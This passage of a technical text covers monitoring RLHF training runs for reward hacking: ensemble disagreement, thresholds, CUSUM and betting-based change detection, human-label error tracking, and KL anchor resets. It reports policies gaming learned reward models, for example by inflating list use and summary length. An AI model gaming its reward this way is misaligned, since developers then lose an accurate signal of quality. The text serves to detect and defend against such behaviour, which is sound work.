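Disagreement also fails as a signal when all the models make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against the average score of five reward models. Roughly half of the trained policy's answers were in list format, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. In the summarization task, summaries doubled in length. Training against most of the individual models had similar effects, so the models broadly scored these changes as improvements.

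Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can separate an answer's true quality from an error that all the reward models share. Suppose three reward models all give an answer a score of 1. Its true quality could be 1, with no errors, or −1, with a shared error of 2. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human labels.

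Their formulas also show how much error can stay hidden. Suppose J models have errors with variance 1 and an average correlation of ρ between pairs. The variance of the error in their mean score, and the expected variance of the scores around that mean, are

error in the mean = 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J

disagreement = (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The two shares add up to 1. With four models and ρ = 0.56, about two-thirds of the error variance stays in the mean, where it can't be detected from disagreement, and the other third appears as disagreement. Four such models reduce error only as much as 1.5 independent ones would. Afrin and Shihab found a figure close to 1.5 when they tested real reward models, but they judged quality with another learned model. As they point out, that model's mistakes are indistinguishable from an error shared by all the others, so the real figure could be higher than 1.5.

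### Thresholds from healthy runs

A common way to set a threshold is to resample the starting policy. Bukharin and colleagues, for example, count an answer as out of distribution if its disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the supervised model's outputs. That was reasonable for their purpose of collecting strange answers to retrain the reward model.

A threshold based only on batches from the frozen starting policy would trigger an alarm almost immediately during training. With 1,000 outputs per batch, the standard error of the mean score, estimated by resampling, is about 0.032, so a threshold of three standard errors is about 0.095. If the score rises by 0.02 per update, it passes that threshold at the fifth update, even in a healthy run. Batches from the frozen policy can be used to measure noise and expose bugs, but they contain no harmless drift, so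 the team also needs to know how high the score climbs when training goes well.

The team should therefore do several healthy training runs, in which the reward model stays reliable to the end when checked against human labels or a gold model. For each run, it records the highest value that the batch statistic reaches at any checkpoint. Using the highest value also accounts for testing each run at many checkpoints. If nine healthy runs peak at 3.1, 3.4, 3.8, 4.0, 4.4, 4.7, 5.2, 5.9 and 6.3, the team could set the threshold at 6.3.

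The p-value formula then applies to whole runs instead of single outputs. If a tenth healthy run comes from the same process as the other nine, each of the ten is equally likely to have the highest peak, so the chance that the new run's peak exceeds 6.3 is at most 10%. A 5% false-alarm rate requires 19 healthy runs and a 1% rate requires 99, which is more than most teams could do at full scale.

The new run also has to resemble the healthy ones in everything that affects drift, including the learning rate, the KL penalty, the prompts and the number of updates. Extra runs take less compute with smaller models, but it isn't known whether the resulting thresholds also work for larger ones. No published work seems to have tested thresholds set from repeated healthy runs, so the only support for the approach is the statistical argument.

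### Labelled error at each score level

Healthy runs show how much drift is normal, but a run could drift further and still be fine. The team can find out where the reward model stops working by having people label a small sample of outputs at each level of the novelty score. Suppose the labelers compare 200 pairs of answers in each of four score bands, with these results.

| Novelty score | Reward model agrees with people | 95% range |
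|---|---|---|
| below 2 | 74% | 68–80% |
| 2 to 4 | 71% | 65–77% |
| 4 to 6 | 65% | 58–72% |
| above 6 | 56% | 49–63% |

If the team requires 65% agreement, only outputs scoring above 6 clearly fall short. A cautious team might set the single-output cutoff at 4, because true agreement for outputs scoring between 4 and 6 could be as low as 58%. If agreement had been about the same in every band, the score would not predict the reward model's errors, and no threshold on it would help.

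The same table gives a threshold for the batch. Suppose that at some checkpoint 10% of outputs score below 2, 20% score 2 to 4, 40% score 4 to 6 and 30% score above 6. The expected agreement is

0.1 × 74% + 0.2 × 71% + 0.4 × 65% + 0.3 × 56% = 64%,

which is just below the requirement, so the monitor should raise an alarm. An alarm based on expected agreement is easier to interpret than one based on a distance.

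The number of labels needed depends on the size of the effect. In the experiments of Dai and colleagues, agreement with the gold model was 9 to 18 percentage points lower on answers containing tokens that would rarely appear in the reward-training data. With 100 pairs per band, a 16-point difference would be about 2.4 standard errors, but a 9-point difference would be only about 1.4. With 400 pairs per band, the 9-point difference would be about 2.8 standard errors.

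Stronger guarantees need much more data. Afrin and Shihab tried to put a firm upper limit on the error of the highest-scoring answer among several, using 80 pairs of answers to school mathematics problems. The limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

High-scoring outputs come mostly from late checkpoints, so a simple comparison of score bands may partly reflect differences between early and late checkpoints. The team can reduce this problem by sampling every band at each checkpoint where it occurs. It should also keep labelling some low-scoring outputs during the run, because the reward model can be wrong about familiar-looking answers too.

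### Misses and false alarms

The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. If people respond by labeling 200 more pairs at three minutes each, a false alarm wastes ten hours of work. A miss could waste hundreds of updates or, worse, let a flawed model reach users. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, an alarm is worth raising whenever the probability of a real problem exceeds 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%.

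In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, 20 go wrong. A low threshold catches 16 of the bad runs and raises false alarms in 8 of the 80 healthy ones. A higher threshold catches 12 and raises 4 false alarms. If each false alarm has a penalty of 1 and each miss a penalty of 20, the total is 8 + 4 × 20 = 88 for the low threshold and 4 + 8 × 20 = 164 for the higher one, so the low threshold is better even though a third of its alarms are false.

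This sum leaves out the risk that frequent false alarms lead the team to ignore real ones. Two thresholds can help. Crossing the lower one triggers a small round of labelling, and crossing the higher one pauses the run until the labels are in. Regular checkpoints also reduce the work lost when drift is missed, provided someone notices the problem before release, because the team can go back to an earlier policy instead of starting again.

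## Adding up evidence over many checkpoints

A monitor that runs an ordinary 1% test every 10 updates makes 60 checks in a run of 600 updates. If the checks are independent and the policy never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 45%. With a check at every update, the chance is 99.8%.

Repeated checks can produce errors more often than intended, even if each new batch is added to the data already collected. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* shows this with simulated yes-or-no data and a standard formula for a lower bound on the average. The bound should be wrong 10% of the time, and it was wrong about that often when computed once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When it was recomputed as the sample grew to 1,000, the share of sequences with at least one wrong bound soon passed 10%.

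The obvious correction is to make each check stricter. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at 1% over 60 checks, the team can allow each check a risk of only about 0.017%, which raises the threshold from 2.3 standard errors to 3.6. If the team doesn't know how many checks it will run, it can give each successive check a smaller share of the 1%, for example in proportion to 1/i² for check number i. The threshold then rises to about 4.6 standard errors by the 60th check.

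Strict thresholds miss slow drift because each check ignores the earlier ones. If the novelty statistic is one standard error too high at 20 checkpoints in a row, no single reading comes close to the threshold of 3.6, but together the readings are 4.5 standard errors above what an unchanged policy would produce.

### The cumulative-sum rule

The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, carries evidence over from one checkpoint to the next:

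S(t) = the larger of 0 and S(t−1) + x(t) − k, with an alarm when S(t) reaches h.

Here x(t) is the gap between the mean novelty score at checkpoint t and the reference mean, in units of the gap's noise. Subtracting the allowance k at every step keeps small readings from building up, and the floor at 0 stops a long run of low readings from cancelling later evidence.

Suppose the gap grows by 0.05 standard deviations per checkpoint, with k = 0.5 and h = 5. Without noise, S(t) stays at 0 through checkpoint 10, where the gap equals k. It then rises to 0.75 at checkpoint 15, 2.75 at checkpoint 20 and 5.25 at checkpoint 24, where it first exceeds h and triggers the alarm. Testing each checkpoint separately with a threshold of 3 standard deviations would not trigger an alarm until checkpoint 60.

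With independent normal noise and no drift, the two rules have similar false-alarm rates. The cumulative sum takes about 930 checkpoints on average to give a false alarm, and the single check about 740. When there is drift, noise narrows the gap in speed, because one unusually high reading is enough to cross the single check's threshold of 3. About half of all runs with this ramp would cross it by checkpoint 31. The cumulative sum is still faster, but by less than the noise-free figures of 24 and 60 checkpoints suggest.

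This ramp is much slower than the drift in the earlier examples. With 512 outputs per checkpoint, the noise in the batch mean is 0.044 standard deviations of the scores, so the ramp moves the mean by only 0.0022 standard deviations per checkpoint. A policy that moves 0.02 per update, checked every 10 updates, would set off any of these rules at the first or second check. Adding up evidence matters when drift is very slow or when each checkpoint supplies little data, as with human labels.

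The best k depends on the size of the shift to be detected. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2024) derives the log-likelihood ratio for a jump of μ standard deviations, given a reading x, as μ(x − μ/2). So k should be half the jump, or 0.5 for a jump of one standard deviation. A smaller k is better for slower drift. With k = 0.25 and h = 8, the rule has about the same false-alarm rate as the single-check threshold of 3. Again ignoring noise, on a ramp of 0.01 per checkpoint it raises an alarm at checkpoint 65, compared with 82 for k = 0.5 and 300 for the single check.

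CUSUM is optimal in some standard senses when the distributions before and after the change are known and only the time of the change is unknown. Drift in a policy doesn't meet those conditions, so CUSUM is a sensible choice here but isn't guaranteed to be the best one.

The method also needs a fixed reference. If each checkpoint is instead compared with the one five before it, the ramp of 0.05 per checkpoint gives an input of 0.25 every time, which is less than k, so nothing accumulates.

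### Conformal p-values and testing by betting

CUSUM's usual false-alarm figures assume the noise has a known shape. Conformal tests avoid this assumption by using only the rank of each new score. Here the conformal p-value, p, is the share of reference outputs that score below the new one, as in the growing-pool example. It averages 0.5 if nothing has changed. Unlike the p-values for flagging single outputs, it is near 1 for a very novel output.

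Testing by betting turns a series of these values into a running measure of evidence. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that something has changed. Before each output, the gambler chooses a stake η between −2 and 2, and the output then multiplies the wealth by

1 + η(p − 0.5).

With η = 1, an output with p = 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and one with p = 0.2 multiplies it by 0.7. If the outputs have not changed, the average multiplier is 1, so no betting strategy makes a profit on average. If the outputs become more novel, high values of p become common and the wealth grows when the stake is positive. At an average growth of 10% per step, the wealth passes 100 after 49 steps.

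If nothing has changed, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 and triggers an alarm is at most 1%. If a gambler who stops at 100 reached it more than 1% of the time, their average final wealth would exceed their starting wealth of 1, which is impossible in a fair game. This result, Ville's inequality, holds however often the monitor checks the wealth and however long it runs. It also holds if the stake changes after every output, so software can learn the stake from earlier values.

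CUSUM offers a weaker guarantee. It ensures a minimum average time to a false alarm, but a long enough run will still produce one. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* points out that the average can mislead even over a short run. A rule that gives a false alarm at the first checkpoint half the time, and otherwise at checkpoint 2,000, has an average of about 1,000 checkpoints. The relevant measure for a training run of known length is the chance of a false alarm before it ends, which is about 6% over 60 checkpoints for k = 0.5 and h = 5.

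Vovk and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their rule raises an alarm when wealth has grown by a factor of c since its lowest earlier point, and the average time between false alarms is at least c. This bound is very conservative. The CUSUM rule with k = 0.5 and h = 5 corresponds to c = 148, but its average time between false alarms is about 930.

The standard conformal test compares each new observation with a growing pool of earlier ones, so slow drift enters the pool and becomes harder to detect. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* tried such tests on a simulated classifier as the proportions of its two classes changed, with 50 runs per scenario. The tests consistently detected only the sharp drift and were much less sensitive to two slow ones.

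Speed may not be the only reason, because the slow shifts were also smaller. One class's share of the data rose from 10% to 90% in the sharp scenario, but by only 35 percentage points in each slow scenario. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the tests would detect a slow shift as large as the sharp one.

### Betting against a fixed reference

A fixed reference doesn't absorb the drift, but every new output is compared with the same finite sample. If the reference scores happen to be slightly low, new outputs will tend to rank high, and the gambler's wealth can grow even if the policy never changes. With 500 reference outputs, the average rank is typically off by about 0.013. A gambler with the ideal stake would reach a wealth of 100 from that error alone after about 4,600 outputs, or nine batches of 512.

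Shaer and colleagues deal with this by charging for each bet. Leaving out a scaling constant, their multiplier is

1 + η(p − 0.5) − |η|ε,

where ε is the margin for error from the earlier discussion of reference size, 0.061 for 500 outputs and 0.019 for 5,000 at 95% confidence. The gambler now profits in the long run only if the average rank differs from 0.5 by more than ε. For normal scores, that means a shift of more than 0.22 standard deviations with the smaller reference, or 0.07 with the larger one. Smaller shifts may never set off the alarm, however long they last.

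The expected delay depends on how far the average rank exceeds this margin. According to the bound Shaer and colleagues prove for an immediate jump, halving the excess roughly quadruples the delay.

The total risk of a false alarm can also exceed the 1% limit set by an alarm at 100, because that limit holds only if the reference falls within its margin. At 95% confidence, there is up to a 5% chance that it doesn't, so the total risk could be nearly 6%. To limit the total to 1%, a team could use 99.5% confidence and an alarm at 200. With 5,000 reference outputs, the higher confidence raises ε only from 0.019 to 0.024.

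Kuang and Xia replace the safety margin with exact probabilities for the next output's rank, given the earlier ranks. For example, nine reference scores leave ten gaps, and the first new score is equally likely to fall into any of them. If it lands in the top gap, the chance that the next one lands there rises from 1/10 to 2/11, because the first result suggests that the top gap is wider than average. Bets that use these updated odds are fair without a safety margin.

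A test that bets only on the average rank will miss changes that leave that average the same. For example, if the policy's answers become more alike and their scores move towards the middle of the reference range, the average rank stays at 0.5 and the wealth doesn't grow. One remedy is to split the starting wealth between a bet on the average and a bet on the spread. The false-alarm guarantee then applies to the total wealth.

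### Restarting the bets

When there is no drift, the gambler can also lose money on small bets, and a learning rule that has processed thousands of ordinary outputs may be slow to raise the stake once drift begins. Shaer and colleagues reduce the losses by setting small stakes to zero, but the team must then choose a cutoff.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* divides a starting wealth of 1 among many betting strategies, with one starting at each round. Each strategy bets nothing until its round comes. If a change occurs after round 4,000, the next strategy to start has lost nothing on earlier rounds, and its bets have not been shaped by data from before the change.

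That gambler starts with only about 0.0000025 of the original wealth, but successful bets multiply wealth, so the small start adds only a modest delay. To reach 100 alone, the gambler needs about three times as much growth, on a logarithmic scale, as the one who started at round 1. Because the gamblers share a single starting fund, the limit on the chance of ever giving a false alarm still holds. If each newcomer instead brought a fresh unit of wealth, the method could guarantee only a minimum average time to a false alarm.

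The paper tested this method on normally distributed scores that either jumped by one standard deviation or drifted steadily. It compared the method with the test by Shaer and colleagues and with the standard growing-pool test, raising an alarm when wealth reached 20. Each round supplied one score. The table gives the median number of rounds from the start of the change to the alarm.

| Change | Quiet rounds before it | Restarting test | Shaer and colleagues | Growing pool |
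|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 1 | 0 | 22 | 24 | 31 |
| Jump of 1 | 4,000 | 54 | 216 | 227 |
| Drift of 0.015 per round | 0 | 65 | 64 | 67 |
| Drift of 0.015 per round | 4,000 | 88 | 179 | 197 |
| Drift of 0.03 per round | 0 | 41 | 43 | 47 |
| Drift of 0.03 per round | 4,000 | 60 | 142 | 161 |
| Drift of 0.05 per round | 0 | 31 | 33 | 38 |
| Drift of 0.05 per round | 4,000 | 47 | 126 | 146 |

Slower drift takes more rounds to detect, but the scores have moved less by the time it is detected. With no quiet period, the restarting test detected the slowest drift after the scores had moved about 1.0 standard deviations and the fastest after about 1.6.

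The drift of 0.05 per round matches the ramp in the CUSUM example, where CUSUM raised the alarm at checkpoint 24 when there was no noise. The restarting test took 31 rounds, a small extra delay given that its guarantee covers a run of any length and doesn't depend on the distribution of the scores.

Restarting made a big difference after 4,000 quiet rounds but hardly any when the change began immediately. A policy begins to change at the first update, so monitoring its outputs should give results like those in the rows with no quiet period. Restarting would be more useful for monitoring the reward model's error, which may stay steady for hundreds of updates before it rises.

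Exact calculation for 12,000 rounds took 43 seconds, but memory use grows with the square of the number of rounds, so a computer with 32 GiB can handle only about 20,000 rounds. A run with 307,000 outputs would therefore need one bet per batch instead of one per output.

### Where training runs break the assumptions

These tests treat any change as a problem, as do thresholds set from the frozen starting policy, but the policy changes from the first update. If the policy moves 0.02 standard deviations per update and writes 512 outputs each time, the wealth in the fixed-reference test would pass 100 at about the ninth update, given 5,000 reference outputs and ideal stakes. The 1% limit on false alarms therefore doesn't cover alarms in a healthy run.

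The outputs from one checkpoint also share the same parameters, so they can all shift together. Suppose the policy's mean score varies harmlessly between checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Sampling 512 outputs reduces the sampling noise to 0.044 but does not reduce this variation, so the total noise is 0.11. The 512 outputs are then only as informative as about 84 independent ones. A 1% test that ignores the variation between checkpoints would give a false alarm at about 17% of them.

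One remedy is to reduce each checkpoint to a single number and measure how much that number varies in healthy runs. But neighbouring checkpoints are related too, since each policy starts from the previous one's parameters. A run that drifts faster than average early on may well keep drifting faster, which would make a series of high readings weaker evidence than it seems.

The experiments on the betting tests described above used synthetic scores and image classifiers, so they don't show how well the tests would work given these features of a training run.

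### Allowing a stated amount of drift

The simplest adjustment is to test whether the policy has moved further than the team allows, instead of whether it has moved at all. For normal scores, a shift of one standard deviation raises the average rank to 0.76. The gambler can therefore bet that the average is above 0.76, with the multiplier

1 + η(p − 0.76 − ε),

where η is positive and small enough to keep the multiplier from going negative. With ε = 0.019, the gambler can expect to profit only after a shift of about 1.09 standard deviations. The false-alarm guarantee now covers every policy within the allowance, even if it changes at each update.

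Ranks can't represent a large allowance, because they can't exceed 1. A shift of three standard deviations already gives an average rank of 0.983. Adding the margin of 0.019 takes the break-even point above 1, so the test could never raise an alarm.

CUSUM on the scores themselves has no such ceiling. The team can record the average path m(t) of healthy runs and use x(t) − m(t) as the input, so that only drift beyond the normal amount accumulates. The usual values of h don't apply because the excesses within a run are correlated, but the team can set h from the highest S(t) reached in healthy runs. As with any measure of drift, the team can't tell from it whether the reward model has failed.

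*WATCH* adapts to mild shifts by reweighting the reference examples to match the new mixture of inputs. In the earlier example, 20% of the reference prompts and 40% of the current ones ask for code. Giving each code example a weight of 2 and each other example a weight of 0.75 makes the mixtures match, and the novelty score no longer appears to rise.

The paper illustrates the approach with a hypothetical model that predicts sepsis from a patient's age. If the patients become somewhat younger, within a range that the training data cover well, the monitor adjusts the weights and raises no alarm. If they become much older than the training patients, reweighting can't compensate and the monitor raises an alarm. It also raises an alarm if a new microbe makes children sicker while the patients' ages stay the same. A separate test on the inputs alone determines when the monitor starts adjusting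 and helps to identify the cause of an alarm.

Reweighting could handle a change in the prompts during a training run. In principle it could also handle drift in the outputs, because a developer can compute the right weight for each output of the starting policy, which is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. But as the policy moves, a few reference outputs soon carry nearly all the weight. In the normal example, the effective sample size of 5,120 reference outputs falls to about 94 once the mean has moved by 2, and to less than one once it has moved by 3. At 0.02 per update, the reference is no longer useful by update 150.

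*WATCH* also needs labels to check whether the model's predictions are still right. For the reward model, people would provide these labels by comparing pairs of answers.

### Tracking the reward model's error

If the team has to collect labels anyway, it can test the reward model's error directly. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* describes a method for any model whose errors people can check. Before monitoring starts, the team measures the error on familiar data and computes an upper bound on it. During monitoring, the team updates a lower bound on the current error that remains valid under repeated checking. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a stated tolerance.

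Suppose the reward model disagrees with people on 26% of pairs before the run, with an upper bound of 28.5%, and the team tolerates another five percentage points above that bound. The alarm should then sound only if the error rate exceeds 33.5%. A change in the policy's outputs, however large, is no longer enough by itself to trigger it.

Testing by betting shows how many labels this might take. To test for a rise to 45%, the gambler can multiply the wealth by 1.34 whenever the reward model disagrees with the label and by 0.83 whenever it agrees. This game is fair at an error of 33.5% and unfavourable to the gambler below that. If the true error is 45%, the wealth reaches 100 after about 160 labelled pairs. If the true error is 40%, reaching 100 takes about 500 pairs even with the ideal bet. At three minutes per pair, the labelling takes eight hours in the first case and 25 in the second.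 In practice the team would need more labels, because it doesn't know the true error and has to learn the right bet.

The paper tested the method on images of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points and 50 runs for each kind of distortion. Moving the digits within the image was the only distortion that consistently harmed the classifier, although it looks like one of the mildest to a person. Other distortions were plainly visible but did little damage. A monitor that measured how unusual the images looked could easily have ranked the distortions by harm in the wrong order.

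*WATCH* argues that methods of this kind tend to detect harmful shifts more slowly than conformal tests and need more data, which is a disadvantage when people have to supply the labels. But a conformal test that uses only the outputs is faster partly because its task is easier, and *WATCH* itself uses labels to detect harm that doesn't show in the inputs.

The version of the test designed for drift tracks the average error since monitoring began, so it responds slowly. Suppose the error rises steadily from 26% to 46% over 600 updates. The error passes 33.5% at update 225, but the average doesn't reach 33.5% until update 450. Sampling noise delays the alarm further.

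Starting a new error test at each checkpoint would help, because a test started at update 225 would ignore the earlier, healthier period. Dividing a single starting wealth among these tests would preserve the limit on the chance of ever giving a false alarm. The theory behind *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* covers ranks against a fixed reference, but dividing wealth this way works for any set of bets that are fair or unfavourable when nothing is wrong.

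Shared parameters are also less of a problem for error tracking. At each checkpoint, the team can sample new answers to held-out prompts and choose random pairs to label. If those answers and labels are not used in training, the chance that a sampled pair reveals an error equals the reward model's error rate at that checkpoint, whatever path the policy took to get there. If the team chose only the most novel answers, this would no longer hold, and the measured error rate would probably be too high.

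The team can still use drift to decide how many pairs to label. For example, it might label 10 random pairs per checkpoint while the policy stays within its drift allowance and 50 once the policy exceeds it. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, as long as the team chooses the number before seeing the new labels. If the error had risen to 45%, collecting 160 labels would take 16 checkpoints at the lower rate and four at the higher one.

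## Renewing the reference after the reward model is retrained

When labels show that the reward model has stopped working on the policy's outputs, the team will probably retrain it and continue training the policy. The KL anchor and the detector's reference set may then each need updating. Changing the anchor affects how the policy learns, while changing the reference set affects what triggers an alarm. The two are easy to confuse because, in many runs, the supervised model is the anchor and also generated the reference outputs.

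A team can move the anchor whenever this helps training, but it should move the reference only when it has evidence that the reward model works on the new outputs. If a script updates both together, the novelty reading drops to about zero, even though the policy hasn't changed and nobody has checked its answers.

### Moving the KL anchor during a long run

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long training project in which researchers reset the reference policy several times. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic and instruction following, and used programs to check the answers. The KL penalty had a small weight (β = 0.0001), but it came to dominate the training objective as the policy moved away from the reference, and the updates shrank.

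The researchers intervened mainly when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving, sometimes with a sudden jump in KL divergence. Each reset replaced the anchor with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimizer's state, which holds running averages of past gradients. The first reset followed a period of instability and falling validation scores. Training resumed with the same settings, and the scores improved again. Later resets are harder to interpret because other things changed too. For example, the researchers doubled the number of answers per prompt in a stage that included two resets. Even the first reset changed both the anchor and the optimizer's state, so the improvement can't be attributed to either one alone.

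Because programs checked the answers, the new anchors couldn't lead the policy beyond the range of a learned reward model. But in the third stage the policy began to repeat its answers without stopping, and NVIDIA responded by penalizing answers that didn't end properly. If the researchers had taken a new anchor at that point without also penalizing these answers, the KL penalty would have helped preserve the repetition.

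Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, is more cautious about moving the anchor. Verma describes a failure in which the reward rises steadily, the KL divergence from the anchor grows without limit, and held-out evaluation scores fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. Verma recommends a stronger penalty, with β at least 0.001, or stopping earlier. Refreshing the anchor about every 100 steps is another option, but only for algorithms designed around a moving anchor. If the anchor is meant to keep the policy close to the base model's abilities, refreshing it weakens that link and changes what the logged KL divergence measures.

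The two accounts mostly concern different problems. NVIDIA's penalty had started to block useful learning, whereas in Verma's example the penalty is already too weak and a reset would briefly remove it. A KL chart alone can't distinguish them, since the divergence rises in both cases. The team also needs to look at held-out quality, although NVIDIA sometimes reset the anchor after quality had fallen.

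There is also a theoretical argument for resetting the reference. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that basic policy-gradient training can make the best answers extremely rare even while the average reward rises. In their example, the base model needs at most six tries on average to produce a best answer, but training can still take exponentially many steps to find the best policy. A penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy eventually reach the best answers is too weak to keep them from becoming rare along the way. With resets, the penalty can be strong at every stage while the policy still moves far from the base model in small steps.

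That analysis assumes the reward model is correct. If it is wrong, resets also help the policy reach the outputs that the reward model overrates. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that i stages of training with resets between them have the same optimal policy as a single stage with a penalty of β/i.

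In the earlier example, the supervised model writes a poor output 2% of the time, and the reward model scores it 0.1 higher than the ordinary outputs. With β = 0.1 and a new anchor after each stage, training to convergence gives these results.

| Stage | Share of poor outputs | KL from current anchor | KL from supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.02 nats | 0.02 nats |
| 2 | 13% | 0.04 nats | 0.14 nats |
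| 3 | 29% | 0.09 nats | 0.55 nats |
| 4 | 53% | 0.12 nats | 1.38 nats |
| 5 | 75% | 0.11 nats | 2.39 nats |

A team that logged only the divergence from the current anchor would never see more than 0.12 nats. A detector whose reference moved with the anchor would have the same problem.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Retraining a reward model normally requires new labels, but in 2025 Ackermann and colleagues proposed an off-policy correction method that reuses the old ones. The method addresses a mismatch they identified between the outputs a reward model was trained on and those it later has to score.

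Suppose quality rises with length up to 300 words and then falls, and the reward model can represent only a straight line. The best line slopes upwards for answers of up to 200 words and downwards for answers of 300 to 500 words. More comparisons between the shorter answers would only make the estimate of the upward slope more precise, so a policy that has learned to write long answers needs a different reward model.

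Importance weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to the old comparisons that resemble what the policy writes now. Each comparison's loss is multiplied by

w = (π(A)/ρ(A)) × (π(B)/ρ(B)),

where A and B are the two answers, π is the current policy and ρ is the supervised model that wrote them. If the policy has moved from 50% long answers to 90%, the ratio is 1.8 for a long answer and 0.2 for a short one. A comparison between two long answers then has a weight of 3.24, a mixed pair 0.36, and two short answers 0.04. Pairs of long answers were a quarter of the original data but now carry 81% of the total weight.

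With enough data, the reweighted reward model converges to the best fit for the current policy's outputs, without any new labels. The method requires the probability the original model gave each answer, which a team may not have if the comparisons came from several models. It can't supply information that the old comparisons lack. A language model gives every answer some probability, so reweighting works in theory for any shift, but a finite dataset may contain no examples of the policy's new behaviour.

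As with reweighted reference outputs, a few comparisons can soon account for most of the total weight. If the policy makes each of an answer's 50 tokens 10% more likely, the answer's ratio is about 117, and a pair of such answers has a weight of nearly 14,000. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising them to a small power, η, which introduces some bias but makes training more stable. They also compare the policy with a mixture of the old and new distributions, which limits any weight to 10 before flattening.

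In the language-model experiments, flattening made the weights nearly equal. With η = 0.001, a weight of 14,000 becomes 1.01 even without the limit, and a weight as small as e⁻¹⁰⁰ becomes 0.90. The reward model was therefore retrained on nearly the same mixture of comparisons as before, so the weights probably don't explain much of the improvement. A direct test would compare the method with plain retraining, in which η is zero and every comparison counts equally.

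The full method did improve the policies. Ackermann and colleagues trained the policy on 100,000 samples at a time. Between stages, they retrained the reward model on the original comparisons and moved the anchor to the current policy. In the Reddit summarization task, a gold model preferred the summaries of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy to the reference summaries in 73.6% of comparisons after three stages, against 62.9% for ordinary PPO with the same number of samples. The figures are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 2.7 points. On a chatbot task, the gain was only about three points for both models tested.

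### Better results with the same reward model

Ackermann and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately, using the same Pythia model and task but only one seed.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| Value network and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| Anchor moved, reward model unchanged | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

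Moving the anchor alone accounted for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained, about two-thirds. The other 4.2 points are not much larger than the variation between seeds in the main experiment, so it's unclear how much the retrained reward model helped. A team that moves the anchor and retrains the reward model at the same time can't treat a better policy as evidence that the retraining worked.

An overly strict original penalty may explain part of the middle figure. When Ackermann and colleagues kept the original anchor but weakened the penalty, the policy improved but did not match the full method. In a more direct test in the 2026 paper, no fixed penalty did as well as resets. Lowering the penalty from stage to stage, as resets do in theory, helped noticeably but still did not match them.

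Another explanation, from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, is that resets can lead the policy to outputs that the same reward model scores more accurately. They sampled new outputs during a run and had a gold model label them. At the start of each stage, the policy's gradient jumped and the reward rose quickly. After the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and the reward model's loss on the newly labelled outputs fell. They argue that continued training moves the policy away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to an answer changes its score a lot. Such peaks are likely to be errors if true quality changes more smoothly.

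Resets raised the win rate on summarization from 62.2% to 78.1% for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 68.5% to 76.4% for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the search for the best penalty β covered 0.2 to 0.4 with resets and 0.03 to 0.08 without. The higher values fit the theory of Huang, Jiang and colleagues that resets make a stronger penalty practical.

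Resets don't always help, though. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, they made almost no difference on summarization. On the AlpacaFarm instruction-following task, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's win rate was 27.6% with a fixed anchor and 27.1% with resets, while the 3-billion-parameter model's was 52.8% with a fixed anchor and 49.2% with resets. The researchers also report that resets never brought the reward model's loss below its value at the start of training, although penalizing large gradients directly sometimes did. They acknowledge that a policy could settle in a region where the reward is flat but wrong.

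These results show that a reward model's accuracy on current outputs can improve without retraining. If new labels confirm that it has improved, the team can add current outputs to the reference set without changing the reward model. A team that retrains the reward model needs the same labels before adding any outputs.

### Repeated rounds of feedback

Collecting new labels during training gives the reward model information that reweighting can't. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of labelling and retraining. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them in place of human labellers, and the researchers trained a new reward model. They then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. Most configurations used eight seeds.

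Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially when the policy was 50 to 200 nats from the supervised model. Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policy's gold score fell below zero, while the fourth-round policies stayed above zero whether the reward model trained on all the data, only the latest data or an equal-sized sample from every round. Part of the advantage of pooling is the extra data, since by the fourth round the pooled set held about 4,000 comparisons and each alternative about 1,000. The equal-sized sample did slightly better than the latest data alone, which is weak evidence that old comparisons are also worth keeping for their variety.

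With 70-million-parameter models, averaging the reward models from different rounds, or averaging their scores, was no better than using the latest reward model. Combining scores worked considerably better with 160-million-parameter models, so the ranking of these methods may change with scale.

Improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Wolf and colleagues also measured how far the distributions of reward-model and gold scores differed during each round. The difference shrank as the policy approached the outputs in the latest comparisons and grew again as it moved past them. A successful check at the start of a round therefore covers only the outputs near that starting point. Because training against the new reward model pushes the policy away from those outputs, the monitor has to keep running after every renewal.

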